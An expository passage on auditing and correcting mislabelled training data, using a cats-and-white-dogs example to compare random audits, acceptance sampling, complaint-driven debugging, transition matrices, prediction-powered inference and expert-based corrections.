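Consistency hides an error from a cleaning model but not from a human reviewer. Someone who knows what dogs look like will spot a mislabelled white dog as easily as any other mislabelled dog. When 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For an error that affects 0.1% of the data, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks.

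Meeting one error doesn't show whether it belongs to a pattern. Suppose someone checks 200 of the 100,000 photographs of cats and dogs. A random tenth of the dogs have the label "cat" in case A, and all the white dogs do in case B, so these are the expected results:

| Photographs checked | Number | Wrong labels in case A | Wrong labels in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Other dogs | 90 | 9 | 0 |
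| Cats | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both audits find about ten errors, but in case B all of them are on white dogs. If the errors were random, the chance of all ten falling on white dogs would be one in ten billion. In the mixed case, the reviewer would expect five or six errors among the ten white dogs and four or five among the other 90, so the error rate would still be clearly higher for white dogs.

The pattern is easy to see here because people notice colour. A reviewer might miss a faint mark from one hospital's scanner, so it helps to record where each example came from as well as whether its label is right.

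The sample has to be random. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against estimating the error rate from automatically flagged examples, because they are a biased sample. In case B, confident learning flags nothing, so a reviewer who looked only at flagged labels would find no errors.

Small audits give only a rough estimate of the error rate. For a batch of 1,000 labels of which 5% are wrong, Klie and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of error of 4 percentage points with 100 checks and 2.75 points with 200. They suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing for deciding only whether a batch is good enough. In one version, checking stops as soon as the evidence is clear. They simulated this version on CoNLL 2003, a dataset for finding names in text, with errors in 6.4% of its sentences. Under a strict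 standard, it needed an average of 92 checks, while estimating the error rate to within 1 point would have taken at least 803.

But acceptance sampling measures only the number of errors, so it can't distinguish case A from case B. It could accept a batch with a 1% error rate even if every error was on the same kind of input.

The criteria also need to be developed and revised. For medical records, *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) recommends written guidelines with examples of what to include and what to leave out. The team then revises the guidelines as reviewers meet new cases. Each revision can make earlier checks out of date, which adds to the cost.

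### Reviewing by group and source

Some patterns are visible only when a reviewer sees many similar examples together. In the review of RVL-CDIP's 400,000 scanned pages, Larson and Leach gave reviewers batches of 1,000 pages, each from a single category. Press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and the reviewers realised that they were more common under "presentation" only after reading many pages from both categories. One press release labelled "presentation" could be a slip, but a large number of them suggests a labelling convention.

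Grouping can also reduce the number of checks. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 photographs form a distinctive group and all have the wrong label. If software sorts the photographs into 1,000 clusters of 100 and this group gets its own cluster, checking one photograph per cluster is certain to find the error in 1,000 checks. Random checking takes 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the software sorts by background instead and scatters the group across many clusters, 1,000 checks have only about a 63% chance of finding an error. Clustering works best when it groups photographs by the feature that caused the mistake, but nobody knows that feature in advance.

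Reviewers can instead choose the groups themselves. Patterson and colleagues suggest sampling separately from each medical specialty, location or period if the language is likely to differ between them. This guarantees enough checks in small groups, but only in groups that someone thought to define.

Tracing a few errors to their source can make it possible to correct many more. Suppose 20 labellers each handled 5,000 photographs, and only one of them believes that white dogs are cats. He might mislabel about 250 dogs, or 0.25% of the training set. An audit of 1,200 random photographs should find about three of these errors. If nobody else made mistakes, all three would be his. Three unrelated errors would all come from the same labeller only once in 400 times. Someone could then recheck the white animals he labelled "cat" and fix all 250 errors.

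The same approach works for a batch, a guideline or a labelling program if somebody kept records. RVL-CDIP has no record of who assigned the original labels, so Larson and Leach couldn't trace errors to individual labellers.

Fixing the source of systematic errors also prevents new ones. Scale AI, a company that labels data for others, describes workers who drew oversized boxes around objects to make sure the whole object was inside. A model trained on such boxes could make a self-driving car stop unnecessarily. The company says that simple models now check for oversized boxes and that workers who get this feedback learn to draw tighter ones. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in presenting its quality control favourably.

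### A total that someone knows is wrong

People who use a model's results may notice that a total is wrong without being able to identify any individual wrong prediction. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketing company that predicts which online shoppers will stop buying. If a shop adds a step to its checkout, the company's software may mislabel training examples, and the predicted number of lost customers may suddenly drop. The shop's staff can see on a chart that the number is implausible.

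Wu and colleagues built a system called Rain that uses such a complaint to search the training data. If the user expects a count of *X*, Rain measures the complaint as

(Σ *p̂*(*x*) − *X*)²,

where *p̂*(*x*) is the model's probability that example *x* belongs in the count. An influence function then estimates how removing each training example would change this quantity. Rain removes the ten examples whose removal would reduce it most, retrains the model and repeats the process.

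In the main experiment, a model predicted whether two bibliographic records described the same publication. Wu and colleagues changed between 30% and 70% of the "match" labels to "not match", which made 7% to 17% of all labels wrong. They then complained that the model had found the wrong number of matches, and they supplied the correct number.

Each method's score reflects how early the wrong labels appeared in its ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of labels that are wrong. The table also includes two tests on emails, in which a keyword rule labelled every training email containing a certain word as spam.

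| Errors | Share of all labels wrong | Ranking by loss | Ranking by self-influence | Ranking by complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the "match" labels changed | about 12% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Every email with "http" labelled spam | 3.1% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Every email with "deal" labelled spam | 17.5% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The rankings by loss and self-influence got worse as more "match" labels were wrong, because the model began to fit the errors. With the complaint, the search stayed nearly perfect at every error rate tested. A simpler version of Rain, which first guessed which individual predictions to change to make the total correct, scored 0.71. Its guesses were often wrong because many different changes can produce the same total.

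Wu and colleagues chose at random which "match" labels to change in the bibliographic data, so those errors were class-dependent. Complaints were much less effective at finding the keyword errors, which were systematic. They still did better than random rankings, which would have scored about 0.03 for "http" and 0.18 for "deal". The ranking by loss scored far below random for "deal", so it put the wrong labels after most of the correct ones.

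The difference may come from how consistent the labels were. When half of the "match" labels were changed, similar pairs of records had conflicting labels, and the model's predictions for them were uncertain. Removing a few wrong labels could change those predictions. The keyword rules left no such conflict, as in case B.

A complaint about the total number of cats could fail in case B for this reason. Suppose a simple model has a separate weight for each kind of animal and is equally confident about cats and white dogs. Removing a correctly labelled cat then lowers the expected number of cats by the same amount as removing a mislabelled white dog, so the complaint doesn't distinguish between them. A complaint that the model finds too many *white* cats would exclude cats of other colours.

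Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit from more specific complaints. In census data, they changed the labels of some low-income men in their forties to "high income". Complaints about the average for men and the average for people in their forties worked much better together than separately, because the errors were in the overlap between the two groups. Loss ranking found none of these errors, partly because the data had many duplicates.

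Complaining about a total can also take less effort than complaining about individual predictions. When a tenth of the handwritten 1s were labeled "7", one complaint about the number of 1s was enough to find almost all the wrong labels. It took more than 200 complaints about individual wrong predictions to reach a score of 0.87. The user's expected total doesn't have to be exact, but if it is above the model's total when the correct total is below it, or the reverse, the search looks for the wrong examples.

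When a keyword rule has been recorded, checking it directly is easier than either approach. Only 2.7% of the emails containing "deal" were already labeled "spam", so almost any email a reviewer picked would show that the rule was wrong. For "http", about a quarter of the labels were wrong, so checking 11 emails would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label.

Rain returns a list of suspect examples, and people have to work out the cause. Wu and colleagues cite another system, Data X-Ray, that summarises errors with a common cause. They planned to make Rain faster, extend it to other kinds of data processing and try remedies other than deletion. Separate research since 2023 also deals with totals distorted by wrong labels, but it corrects the total without looking for those labels.

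### Correcting with trusted labels

Trusted labels can show how the recorded labels differ from the truth. One use for them is to estimate a transition matrix. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random photographs and finds 500 cats, all labelled "cat", and 500 dogs, of which 50 are labelled "cat". The estimated chance that a dog gets the label "cat" is 50/500 = 0.1. If *s* is the true share of cats, the recorded share should be

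*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*).

The recorded share in the full dataset is 55%, which gives *s* = 50%. This is right in cases A and B, because the checked photographs have the same mix of animals as the rest.

The matrix fails to correct systematic errors when the mix of dogs changes. Suppose the labellers from case B label a new batch of half cats and half dogs, in which half of the dogs are white. They will label 75% of the animals "cat", and the old matrix will correct this only to 72%. The labellers from case A would still label 55% "cat", and the matrix would correct this to 50%.

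The matrix also can't correct individual labels in case B, because it averages over white dogs and other dogs. Separate matrices for white animals and other animals would solve this, but someone would first have to know that colour matters. Only about 50 of the 1,000 checks would be on white dogs, so the new estimates would be less precise.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a total or an average without a matrix. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of predictions with a small set of trusted labels. Recorded labels can take the place of the predictions. With 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the corrected share is

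average recorded label − average of (recorded label − trusted label),

where the first average covers the full dataset and the second covers only the checked photographs. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 checked photographs are dogs labelled "cat", so the second average is 0.05 and the corrected share is 0.55 − 0.05 = 50%.

The 95% interval depends on the variance of each average. Among the checked photographs, the difference is 1 for 5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The variance of the recorded labels is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. With 1,000 checks and 100,000 photographs, the margin is

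1.96 × √(0.0475/1,000 + 0.2475/100,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points either way. The trusted labels alone would give a margin of 3.1 points, and it would take about 5,000 of them to match the corrected estimate.

The method makes no assumption about the pattern of errors, so it gives the same answer in case A and case B. However, it requires correct trusted labels on a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that when the predictions come from a model trained on the same examples that supply the correction, the model's errors on those examples will be unusually small and the interval will be too narrow.

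Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than one from trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting to the quality of the predictions, but its claim that its intervals always improve on the ordinary ones doesn't hold for small samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. When estimating an average of normally distributed values, predictions help only if their correlation with the trusted values is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of trusted values. The minimum is 0.14 for 50 trusted values and 0.03 for 1,000. The correlation in the cat example is about 0.90, so the recorded labels are probably useful even though the rule doesn't strictly apply to yes-or-no labels.

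*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many checks a team needs. In the cat example, a margin of 1 point would take about 2,000 checks with the recorded labels and about 9,600 without them.

The corrected share may be enough for a survey, but computing it doesn't change any labels in the training set, so a model trained on case B would still label white dogs as cats. Someone could use the same 1,000 checks to look for the pattern, since about 50 of them would turn up a mislabeled white dog.

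### When the checkers share the mistake

Suppose the people who check the labels in case B also believe that white dogs are cats. They audit 200 randomly chosen photographs and find no errors. The usual calculation then puts the noise rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, although the true rate is 5%. Sorting the photographs by colour or labeller doesn't help, because the checkers accept every label.

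Prediction-powered inference also gives a wrong answer with a narrow margin of error. The checkers agree with every recorded label, so the average difference is zero and the estimated share of cats stays at 55%. The margin shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3 because the checks find no errors in the labels.

Written criteria can correct the misconception only if they come from a source other than the labels. Larson and Leach had to base their criteria on the contents of each category. In case B, every white dog is labeled "cat", so criteria written this way would define white dogs as cats.

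Bringing in an expert can help if the expert doesn't share the mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a correction with two stages. Ordinary checkers label a random sample, and an expert decides the correct label for a random part of that sample. In its simplest form, the corrected share is

recorded share + average of (checkers' label − recorded label) + average of (expert's label − checkers' label).

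If the expert reviews 200 of the 1,000 checked photographs and finds ten white dogs that the checkers called cats, the estimate is 0.55 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.50, or 50%, with a margin of about 3 points. In simulations and an experiment with Wikipedia comments, the method's intervals were about as reliable as they should be. When the ordinary checkers' labels were informative, its estimates had 10% to 17% less error than estimates that used only the expert's labels from the sample.

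Many projects send an expert only the examples on which the checkers disagree. In case B, the checkers agree on every white dog, so the expert would never see one. Chew and Williams let the expert see more of the disputed examples, but they require every kind of example to have some known chance of selection. They also assume that the expert's procedure defines the right answer, so if that procedure contains the same misconception, the corrected estimate will too.

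Some methods try to do without trusted labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines labels from at least three sources, such as different language models. Like the Dawid–Skene method, its method assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but only among examples with the same true class and observed features. The sources can therefore all make more errors on the same kind of text, as long as the observed features capture what makes it difficult.

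This could work when the labels are inconsistent. Suppose three labellers each call white dogs "cat" 55% of the time, independently, and never call a cat "dog". Any white animal with at least one "dog" label must then be a dog. From the pattern of mixed labels, one can estimate how often the labellers err, and therefore how many white dogs got three "cat" labels by chance (about 17% of them). In case B, every white dog gets three "cat" labels, so the labels contain no information about which white animals are dogs.

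Egami and Shin can test whether the labels fit their assumption when there are more than three sources, but the test detects disagreement, so it would miss mistakes that the labellers always share. Egami and Shin also recommend using language models from different families, though the models in Kohli's panel came from seven families and still shared many errors.

A count from an independent source can expose a mistake that all the labellers and checkers share. Suppose the photographs show every cat and dog in a town, and the town's licence records list 50,000 dogs. If only 45,000 animals are labelled as dogs, something must be wrong, even if nobody on the project can recognise a white dog. The total wouldn't show which 5,000 animals have the wrong label, but matching individual records to the photographs by owner or address would.
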